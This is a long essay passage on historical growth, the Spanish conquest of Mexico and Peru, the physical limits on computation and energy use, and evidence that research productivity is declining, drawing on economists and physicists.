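The same problem affects other studies that seem to confirm Kremer's. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, also used the atlas. They found that better technology before 1500 led to denser populations but not to significantly higher incomes, as Malthus would predict. Yakovenko's early figures come from a database that also draws on the atlas.

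Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution and thinks a one-off jump around that time fits the data at least as well. A reply posted under his essay accepts that the early data are weak but defends continuous acceleration as the simpler hypothesis. Growth kept accelerating for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and fitting a separate exponential curve to each era takes more adjustable numbers.

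Whether growth appears to accelerate after AD 1 depends heavily on the population estimate for that year. Kremer's appendix includes figures from the demographer John Durand, who put the population at about 300 million in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500, which is growth of 0.035 percent a year. Growing from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 300 million in AD 1 would take 0.043 percent a year, so growth would have slowed slightly after AD 1.

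Population almost certainly grew faster after farming began than before, and much faster still after 1500. We do not know whether it followed Kremer's smooth curve in between. Even if it did not, his basic mechanism could be right, since plagues, wars and the spread of new crops could easily have hidden the pattern.

### The break after 1960

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, an exact day they chose as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1963, at just over 2 percent a year, and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). World population did not fall behind the curve until about 1993, because it had grown faster in the 1960s than the curve predicted (IBTimes UK, *Another Doomsday?*, 2026).

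In Kremer's full model, rising income causes the break. The simple version assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but people can have only so many children. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per person rises. Parents with higher incomes tend to have fewer children, partly because they lose more pay when they take time away from work and partly because they spend more on each child's education. Technology continues to improve, but the gains now go mostly into higher living standards.

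Nobody knows exactly how far population growth will slow. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. Such a fall is very hard to believe because, with 60 to 90 million deaths a year, it would require almost no births for three decades or a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity.

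Growth in economic output did not slow when population growth did, so some researchers look for the hyperbolic pattern in output instead. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the model, the growth rate rises roughly as output to the power of 0.55, so doubling output makes growth about 46 percent faster. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite, with a median predicted date of 2047.

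Roodman does not take this literally, since it conflicts with the laws of physics. He reads it as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks and might speed up greatly or collapse. The main evidence against continued acceleration is that American output per person has grown steadily at about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Roodman points out that economists have no simple theory of why this growth should be so steady, but two centuries of good data are still stronger evidence than guesses spanning ten thousand years.

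### A technological lead in Mexico and Peru

By 1500, the Old World's larger, better-connected population had a long technological lead over the Americas. People on both sides were equally intelligent, so the Spanish conquests are a test of what a technological lead can do by itself.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. His men had steel swords and armour, while their opponents used weapons edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that is very sharp but shatters against steel. The Spaniards won battles against much larger forces. In November they entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as guests, and took its ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner. The following summer, despite the Spaniards' better weapons, the inhabitants drove them out of the city and killed hundreds.

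Before Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan, smallpox reached the city in 1520 and killed many of its people, including Moctezuma's successor. Cortés also gathered tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to destroy Aztec power. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had fought for decades. When he besieged the city in 1521, only about 900 of his soldiers were Spaniards. But technology mattered in the siege too, because the Spaniards used 13 small warships to control the lake around the city and cut off its food.

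Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca ruler Atahualpa seems a stronger case for technology, though surprise also mattered. Pizarro had 168 men at Cajamarca in November 1532, and Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa in the town square with cannon, horses and swords, killed thousands of his followers, and lost no soldiers. Most of the people in the square were unarmed attendants who expected a meeting.

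The Inca empire was also badly divided. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, which broke out after their father died, possibly in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Several peoples the Incas had conquered, including the Cañari and the Huanca, then joined Pizarro. In 1536 an Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cusco and destroyed several relief columns in mountain passes, where horses were of little use. The siege failed, but an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

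It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Pizarro's few men could hardly have survived without horses and steel, but neither they nor Cortés's men could have controlled millions of people without local help. Disease then made it much harder for the survivors to recover and resist. Native populations fell drastically over the following century, though nobody knows by exactly how much. Guinnane cites early twentieth-century estimates of 1.2 to 18 million people in North America north of Mexico before contact.

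Ships also helped the Spaniards, who could send a second expedition if they lost the first, whereas the Aztecs could not attack Spain. Pizarro knew how Cortés had taken Moctezuma prisoner, while Atahualpa apparently knew nothing about the fall of Mexico 11 years earlier.

The Spaniards' lead did not last where disease and local divisions helped them less. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no central ruler to capture. They learned to ride and breed horses, developed tactics against cavalry, and from 1598 destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Most of their territory stayed independent until the nineteenth century. The Mapuche could close much of the gap because people, unlike gorillas, can learn to use what their enemies have invented.

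## What limits does physics set on technology?

Humanity uses about 20,000 times as much energy as it did when farming began. Growth like that can't continue forever, because physics limits speed, energy and information. Technology is already close to some of these limits, but others are so distant that they will hardly affect engineers for centuries.

### Speed and engines

Nothing can carry a signal faster than light, so covering a distance *d* takes at least

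*t* = *d*/*c*,

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A message from London to Sydney, 17,000 kilometres away, needs at least 57 milliseconds. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of *c*, so communication is already near the limit. Even the fastest spacecraft are nowhere near it.

The speed of light also limits computers. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). A faster computer must therefore be more compact, or its parts must work more independently.

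Power stations face a limit that the French engineer Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824. A heat engine produces work by letting heat flow from something hot to something cold. The largest share of the heat it can turn into work is

*η* = 1 − *T*c/*T*h,

where *T*h and *T*c are the hot and cold temperatures in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. With steam at 600 °C (873 K) and surroundings at 300 K, the most an engine can achieve is 66 percent. Good steam plants reach a little under 50 percent. The best gas plants burn their fuel at a much higher temperature and reach about 64 percent, compared with a limit of roughly 84.

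Technology has little room to improve energy conversion. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites estimates that at least half of the energy people use worldwide becomes waste heat during conversion. If the share is close to half, even perfect conversion would only about double the useful energy. But Carnot's limit on efficiency applies only to heat engines. A fuel cell makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction, so it has a different limit.

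### Erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), is that the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever it was before, the difference between the two possible pasts has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

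Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which would allow roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so they could become about three million times more efficient before reaching the limit.

Chips of the present kind will probably stop improving well before they reach the hard limit, which is a factor of three million away. Ho and colleagues estimate that they can become only about 200 times more efficient. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to prevent random heat from flipping its bits, and a chip also uses energy to charge its wires. Sending one bit to another chip takes 7 to 70 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers.

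Landauer's limit is lower at low temperatures, so cooling the computer may look like a way round it. However, a refrigerator obeys Carnot's law too. To move heat *Q* from a cold chip to a warm room, it needs work of at least *Q*(*T*h/*T*c − 1). Adding the heat of the erasure itself gives a total of

*kT*c ln 2 × *T*h/*T*c = *kT*h ln 2,

which is exactly the cost of erasing the bit at room temperature. Cooling helps only if the surroundings are cold as well, as they are in deep space.

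In 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor could serve as a memory bit at about five times Landauer's limit. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the device works at 4.2 K and the estimate leaves out refrigeration. The estimate also rests partly on simulations, because the team did not measure an actual erasure.

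### Reversible computing

Only logical operations that lose information must release *kT* ln 2 of heat. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated, incorrectly, that every logical operation must release this much heat.

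Lloyd describes a gate that avoids the loss, the three-input Toffoli gate. It passes the first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Because the gate keeps those two inputs, it can run backwards and restore all three original values. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that reversible steps like this can carry out any computation. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to undo those results instead of erasing them.

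According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), classical physics sets no known lower limit on the energy a reversible computation needs. The savings so far are modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that a test chip called Ice River used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Reversible circuits need extra parts to store the information they don't erase, and *RENESIS* (2026) finds that they save energy roughly in proportion to how much slower they run. Even an ideal reversible computer would make some errors, and erasing the wrong bits would take at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

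Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit but none of the other limits on computing in this section. Signals still can't travel faster than light, and the limits on operations per second and on storage still apply. Storage may become a bigger problem, since a reversible computer has to keep its intermediate results.

Von Neumann mistook the minimum energy for one way of computing for the minimum for all computing. Microscopy had a similar limit. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate two points closer than about half a wavelength, or some 200 nanometres. His physics was right, but the limit applies only when both points shine at once. More than a century later, researchers made neighbouring molecules light up at different times, located each one separately, and produced images with details of about 20 nanometres.

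### The most that a kilogram can compute

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, derived a limit on how fast any physical system can change. A system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least

Δ*t* = *πħ*/2*E*

to move to a completely distinguishable state. Here *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. If every operation requires such a move, a computer can perform at most 2*E*/*πħ* operations a second. Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy, *mc*², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

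An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each one counts as ten thousand elementary steps, Lloyd's figure is more than 30 orders of magnitude higher. But his computer would have to turn all its matter into energy and would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors alone could require it to radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun. Lloyd estimates a maximum of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, which is still at least 20 orders of magnitude beyond the H100.

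The figure of 5 × 10⁵⁰ also assumes that every operation needs a completely distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, accepts the theorem but rejects this assumption. He designed a quantum system that can perform any number of logical steps while passing through only about three such states. The system is spread over many steps of the computation at once, so the timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order. The longer the computation, the more operations per second the system performs for a given energy. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that deriving a limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can pack information or how fast it can send it.

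The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on storage in 1981. For a system of total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R*, the number of bits is at most

*I* = 2*πRE*/(*ħc* ln 2).

A kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, some 29 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10¹³ bits on a one-terabyte laptop drive. Only black holes are known to reach this limit. Lloyd estimates that a litre of hot radiation could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because the capacity of radiation grows only as (*RE*/*ħc*)^(3/4). *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) gives the same rule. Storing one bit on each nucleus of ordinary matter would give about 10²⁵ bits, still a trillion times the capacity of the laptop drive.

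Critics have tried to find systems that break Bekenstein's limit. The physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided into thin shells by conducting walls, with a single particle of light in one shell. Adding shells increases the number of places where the particle could be, and so the information, without increasing the particle's energy. Bekenstein answered in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the walls have mass, and that including their energy raises the limit far above the information stored. His reply works for complete, isolated systems with weak gravity, for which he intended the formula. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) finds that whether the limit holds in general depends on which systems count and how one defines their size, energy and information.

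### Resources and waste heat

Limits on raw materials are harder to calculate than limits on computers, because people can recycle materials or replace them. The best-known attempt to calculate them is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that simulated how population, farming, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. The physicist Thomas Murphy describes its results in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). In most runs the simulated world collapsed before 2100, often around the middle of this century. Doubling the resources and adding recycling, better technology and strict pollution controls didn't prevent a decline. The simulated world avoided collapse only with a cap on industrial output and births equal to deaths from 1975 onwards.

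Economists attacked the report, partly because its model had no prices, which encourage people to find substitutes when something becomes scarce. Murphy answers that it is too early to dismiss the model, since the world has so far stayed close to the model runs that end in collapse. This is weak evidence for the model, because one without a later collapse could also have predicted the growth so far.

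Substitutes have removed some resource limits. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades because fertiliser depended on nitrate deposits in Chile. He urged chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air, and Fritz Haber succeeded about ten years later.

Murphy's main calculation concerns waste heat, which is harder to avoid because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth has a stable temperature when it radiates as much power as it receives:

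*F*(1 − *a*)*πR*² + *P* = 4*πR*²*σT*⁴.

In this equation,

- *F* is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre
- *a* is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.29
- *R* is Earth's radius
- *P* is the power people use
- *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, which relates temperature to radiated heat
- *T* is the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases.

Murphy adds 33 degrees for greenhouse gases and assumes *P* grows by 2.3 percent a year, roughly the pace of recent history, so energy use rises tenfold every century. The table applies his equation, starting from 14 terawatts (trillion watts) in 2000.

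| Year | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14 | 0.01% | Under 0.01 |
| 2100 | 140 | 0.1% | 0.07 |
| 2200 | 1,400 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 2300 | 14,000 | 11% | 7 |
| 2400 | 140,000 | 114% | 54 |

If energy use kept growing at the rate Murphy assumes, waste heat would match the sunlight Earth absorbs after about 400 years, and the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water about 30 years later. Balbi and Lingam estimate that waste heat is now only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. Murphy uses the calculation to show that the growth must stop, and he does not expect it to continue for 400 years.

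Even if people somehow cut waste heat to a tenth of the energy they used, they would delay the problem by only a century. Solar power helps more because most of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add at most about 30 percent as much heat as fossil or nuclear energy for the same power. But only about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, and if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, people would need all of it in about 400 years.

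### Can the economy grow without more energy?

Economists usually reply that economic growth means growth in value, which need not use more energy. A better song or medical diagnosis may need no more power than a worse one. Murphy accepts that this *decoupling* has been happening. Output has grown by about 3 percent a year and total energy use by about 2 percent, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1 percent a year.

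Murphy gives two reasons why decoupling cannot support growth forever. The first is that efficiency has limits. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps can improve by only a factor of about three. The second is that food and energy would eventually have to become almost free, which he finds absurd. If physical goods make up half the economy when energy use stops growing, and the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, they would be 5 percent of the economy after a century and 0.5 percent after two. Everyone would still need food and energy, and their supply would be fixed. At such low prices, one person could buy them all and raise the price. Murphy expects their share of spending to stop falling at some point, which he thinks would end growth in the rest of the economy too.

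The point about efficiency is sound, but the argument about prices is weaker. Food and energy would become cheap only in relation to incomes, as food already has in rich countries. With eight billion people, someone on an average income could not afford to buy the whole supply for about 960 years at Murphy's growth rate. A fixed share of spending would not stop growth either. If physical goods always took a quarter of spending and never increased, while everything else grew by 3 percent a year, output as economists usually measure it would grow by

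0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 percent a year.

Economic growth would fade if the physical share of the economy kept rising towards 100%. This could happen if people came to want more food, space and energy so much that better services were a poor substitute. Growth could also fade if services stopped improving. The laws of thermodynamics don't imply either outcome.

### Moving industry off Earth

Balbi and Lingam mention that people could also avoid heating Earth by moving factories and computers into space or by using lifeless planets. This works only if the energy is used there too, since power that satellites beam down to Earth still ends up as heat.

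The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some two billion times what reaches Earth. At Murphy's growth rate, energy use would grow a billionfold in nine centuries. It would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. The last step is impossible, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale for such stages in 1964, as a way to classify alien civilisations. On the Kardashev scale, a Type I civilisation uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star, and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned it into a continuous measure,

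*K* = (1/10) log₁₀(*P*/10⁶),

where *P* is power in watts. *2060* (2022) gives his thresholds as 10¹⁶ watts for Type I, 10²⁶ for Type II and 10³⁶ for Type III. Each step of 0.1 is a factor of ten. Four million hunter-gatherers using 240 watts each come to about 0.30, and humanity's present 20 terawatts to 0.73. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts humanity at about 0.67 and reports values from 0.55 to 0.76 under different definitions.

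Reaching Type I would take about 500 times today's energy use. If people produced all of it on Earth from fuels or nuclear reactions, Murphy's equation gives about 5 °C of warming from waste heat alone. When humanity would reach Type I depends heavily on how fast energy production grows. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) finds that world energy production grew by 1.89 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.73. At growth rates within one standard deviation of that average, humanity would reach 2.1 × 10¹⁶ watts, the paper's own threshold for Type I, between 2209 and 6498.

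Expanding into space could not support exponential growth forever. A civilisation that spread in every direction at the speed of light would reach eight times the volume each time its age doubled. At 2.3 percent growth, its energy use would double every 30 years, so it would eventually need more energy than it could reach. Growth in the use of energy and materials and in computing speed must therefore end, probably within a few thousand years at anything like recent rates.

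### How many designs remain?

A limit on energy or matter does not show how much people can still discover about using them. Murphy himself writes that innovation could continue after economic growth ends. A new medicine or a better algorithm need not use more energy than the one it replaces. This is why Forethought counts the room for better software separately from the room for better chips. The Kardashev scale measures only energy use, so a civilisation that learned to do the same work with half the energy would move down it.

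Physics makes the number of possible designs finite. If a litre can store at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, it has at most 2^(1.6 × 10⁴²) distinguishable arrangements, a number with almost 5 × 10⁴¹ digits.

Proteins are a more practical example of a set of designs too large for people to exhaust by trying them all. Living things build proteins as chains from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of 100 amino acids. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer had checked one chain with every operation since the Big Bang, it would have checked fewer than 10⁶⁹ of them.

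Engineers could still run out of useful chains, because nearly all possible chains would do nothing of value. Engineers and evolution can improve a design that already works instead of searching at random, but there is no guarantee that any similar design is better. The laws of physics limit how efficient a lamp or an engine can become, but we can't calculate from them how many worthwhile inventions remain or how much research it would take to find the next one.

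## Are new ideas becoming too hard to find?

Past research is the best evidence of how much research the next invention will need. Economists measure *research productivity*, which is how much a technology improves per unit of effort put into improving it. In most fields they have measured, it has fallen for decades.

### What steady progress costs

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones pointed out a problem with the growth theories of the time. Several of them implied that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of technology. The United States had under 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s, yet productivity was growing no faster. Jones proposed another equation, which Ord writes as

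d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

Its terms are:

- *A*, the level of technology, so that d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves
- *L*, the number of researchers
- *δ*, how productive each researcher is
- *λ*, which is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work (if it is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done)
- *β*, which is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

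Kremer's main model is the special case in which *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology,

*g* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*).

As *A* rises, the last factor shrinks, so growth slows unless the number of researchers rises enough to offset it. To keep *g* constant, the number of researchers has to grow at the rate *βg*/*λ*. With *β* at 3 and *λ* at 1, improving technology by 2 percent a year requires 6 percent more researchers every year, which doubles their number about every 12 years. That can't go on for long once population stops growing, because the number of researchers can't exceed the population.

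Even then, progress would not stop. If the number of researchers stays constant and technology starts out growing at a rate *g*₀, the solution is

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀(1 + *βg*₀*t*)^(1/*β*).

Suppose *β* is 3 and growth starts at 1 percent a year. Technology then takes 233 years to double and another 1,867 years to double again. Growth that slow is a plateau in practice, but the curve has no upper bound. The equation for growth that levels off, by contrast, includes a ceiling *K*. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't show that they are about to run out.

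### Chips, crops and medicines

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how fast the research effort needed to find new ideas has risen. They estimated that effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Sustaining that growth of about 35 percent a year took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell by 94 percent.

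The decline looks gentler per doubling. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a *β* of about 0.2 if *λ* is 1. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that chips would have doubled in density about 10 times by 2014, making them about a thousand times denser instead of two or three million times.

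Other fields show the same pattern:

- Research on better maize seed grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields rose at a roughly steady rate. A broader count, which adds research on protecting crops from pests, shows a smaller increase.
- Research effort on new medicines rose about ninefold from 1970 to the mid-2010s. The number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered somewhat, for an overall fall of about five.
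- For the whole US economy, research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. To keep growth constant, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

The economy-wide figure implies a *β* of about 3, far higher than for chips. The figure is based on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers, hours and machines do not explain.

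Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, questions why a constant percentage increase should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number meant adding 2,300, while doubling a chip with 40 billion transistors means adding 40 billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously.

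This objection works for chips because their *β* is below 1. When *β* is above 1, as it seems to be for the whole economy, each researcher adds less than before even in absolute terms. Most people also ultimately care about the percentage gain, since a fixed gain makes less difference to someone who is already rich.

Another objection is that each line of research yields less over time while new lines open up. Hardly anyone now works on better candles, and a study of candles alone would find that progress had collapsed. The economy-wide figure should in principle include the new lines, but national accounts measure new or free products, such as online maps, poorly, so the figure probably overstates the decline. The error would have to be very large, though, to account for the whole decline.

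### Gordon and Mokyr on the easy discoveries

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the great inventions of the past were exceptional. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised the rate to about 1.0 percent for a decade, before it fell to 0.4 percent. Electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed daily life, and some of those gains could happen only once. Travel, for example, sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, then stopped getting faster.

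Gordon had earlier asked readers whether they would rather keep the electronics of 2002 with running water and indoor toilets, or keep everything invented since 2002 without the plumbing. Few people would give up the plumbing. But this compares a decade of inventions with one of the most valuable inventions ever made, and people would also choose plumbing over the inventions of most decades before 2002.

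The economic historian Joel Mokyr answered Gordon and other pessimists in a column for VoxEU. He argued that science depends on instruments, and that technology keeps improving them, so researchers can make harder discoveries even if the easy ones have been made. X-ray crystallography, which dates from 1912, was crucial forty years later in finding the structure of DNA. Scientists can also search what others know far more quickly than they once could.

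He added that solutions create new problems, so people never run out of things to invent. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and the fertiliser that prevented famines now pollutes water. This is a good reason to expect demand for research to continue, but it does little to show that research will raise living standards. Replacing an antibiotic that no longer works takes another round of research and leaves patients about where they were.

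Better research tools are also consistent with the findings of Bloom and colleagues. Chip researchers made further advances with lithography machines that the engineers of 1971 could not have built, but this took 18 times the effort, partly because they had to develop the machines. Mokyr and Gordon disagree mainly about whether society will keep funding better tools and whether the resulting discoveries will be as valuable as earlier ones.

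### New ideas as combinations of old ones

If inventions are combinations of earlier inventions, a growing stock of ideas should make new ones easier to find. Martin Weitzman developed this argument in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). A stock of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs. If one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, the stock grows to about 6,000 ideas, which make 18 million pairs. The number of possible pairs soon grows faster than any exponential.

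Weitzman concluded that long-run growth would be limited by the effort needed to turn possible ideas into things that work, not by the supply of possible ideas. Nobody can test 18 million pairs by hand, let alone the combinations of three or more.

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), Brian Arthur, an economist who studies complex systems, describes technologies as assemblies of parts that are themselves technologies. A jet engine, for example, contains compressors and turbines that people had already developed for other purposes. In 2006, he and Wolfgang Polak had simulated how new technologies are built from existing ones. Their program started with one simple logic gate, joined components at random, and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs. Those circuits could then become components in later ones.

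After many thousands of steps, the program had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit with the same inputs and outputs could perform any of about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions, so the program would never have found this one by chance alone. It succeeded because simpler circuits were useful in themselves and served as stepping stones. When Arthur and Polak removed the needs that the simpler circuits met, the complicated circuits did not appear. Whether a field can keep advancing may therefore depend less on how many designs are possible than on whether enough of the steps towards a good one are useful in themselves.

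Research productivity can fall even when there are plenty of new combinations to try. In Henrich's model of copying, the best of *N* attempts exceeds the average by an amount proportional to ln *N*. If the quality of new combinations follows a similar distribution, going from 1,000 trials to 2,000 improves the best result by as much as going from a million to two million. Each equal step forward then needs twice as many trials as the last. Jones reached a similar result in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), and also found that growth can stay exponential if the number of combinations people evaluate grows as explosively as Weitzman described. A way to test ideas with few resources would therefore be very valuable.

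### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a decline in the ideas themselves. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing the work it built on. For each paper, they looked at later work that cited the paper or any of its sources, and calculated

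(later works citing only the paper − later works citing both it and its sources) ÷ all these later works.

The score runs from −1 to 1. If 50 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its sources, and 30 cite only the sources, the score is (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. For patents, it fell by about 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed about the same, so growth in the number of less disruptive works accounts for much of the decline.

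In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) attribute the reported decline to papers whose references are missing from the database. If the database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing both that paper and its sources, so the paper automatically gets a disruptiveness score of 1, the maximum. These entries make up a larger share of the older records, and most of the original documents did have references that the database had missed. A plotting error left the entries out of the charts of the score distribution, but they still counted in the averages.

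Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing the faulty entries. That may be right, but the figures of 90 percent and more are no longer reliable. Authors also now list more references and find them more easily, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a discovery and its sources. The findings on chips and crops don't depend on citation data, because transistors per chip and tonnes per hectare measure the technology itself.

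### Forecasts of a ceiling

People have often thought, wrongly, that discovery was nearly over. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics were probably firmly established and future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Within three years physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron.

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval weapons centre, made a forecast precise enough to test. He expected technology to reach a practical plateau, which he called its economic limit, before it reached any limit set by physics.

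Huebner took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The rate peaked in the nineteenth century. He then fitted a bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth, which put the peak in 1873. The area under such a curve is finite, and he treated it as the economic limit of technology. He estimated that humanity had reached 85 percent of that limit in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

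If 7,198 events were 85 percent of the total, only about 1,270 were left for the rest of history, and about 850 of those would come after 2018. Nobody can observe the percentage directly, and compilers of such lists disagree about what counts, but Huebner also used US patents as a second test. Patents granted to Americans, relative to population, had peaked in 1916, which he took as further evidence that invention was approaching a limit. In 2019 the Patent Office granted Americans about 167,000 patents, or roughly 500 per million people. That is about twice the 2005 rate and higher than in any decade of his data. Easier patent rules may explain some of the rise, but his curve implied a decline.

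His method also could not distinguish a limit on technology from new ideas becoming harder to find. In Jones's equation, each person contributes less to growth as technology improves, but technology has no limit. A bell curve fitted to such data would still imply a limit, because the area under a bell curve is finite.

Forecasts that technology as a whole is nearly finished have a poor record, but particular technologies often level off. In 2000 Intel expected to sell 10-gigahertz processors by 2011. Clock speeds stalled at under 4 gigahertz around 2005 because faster chips overheated, and the fastest ordinary processors now reach only about 6. Forecasts of a broader slowdown are sometimes right too. Gordon's pessimism about productivity fitted the 2010s fairly well.

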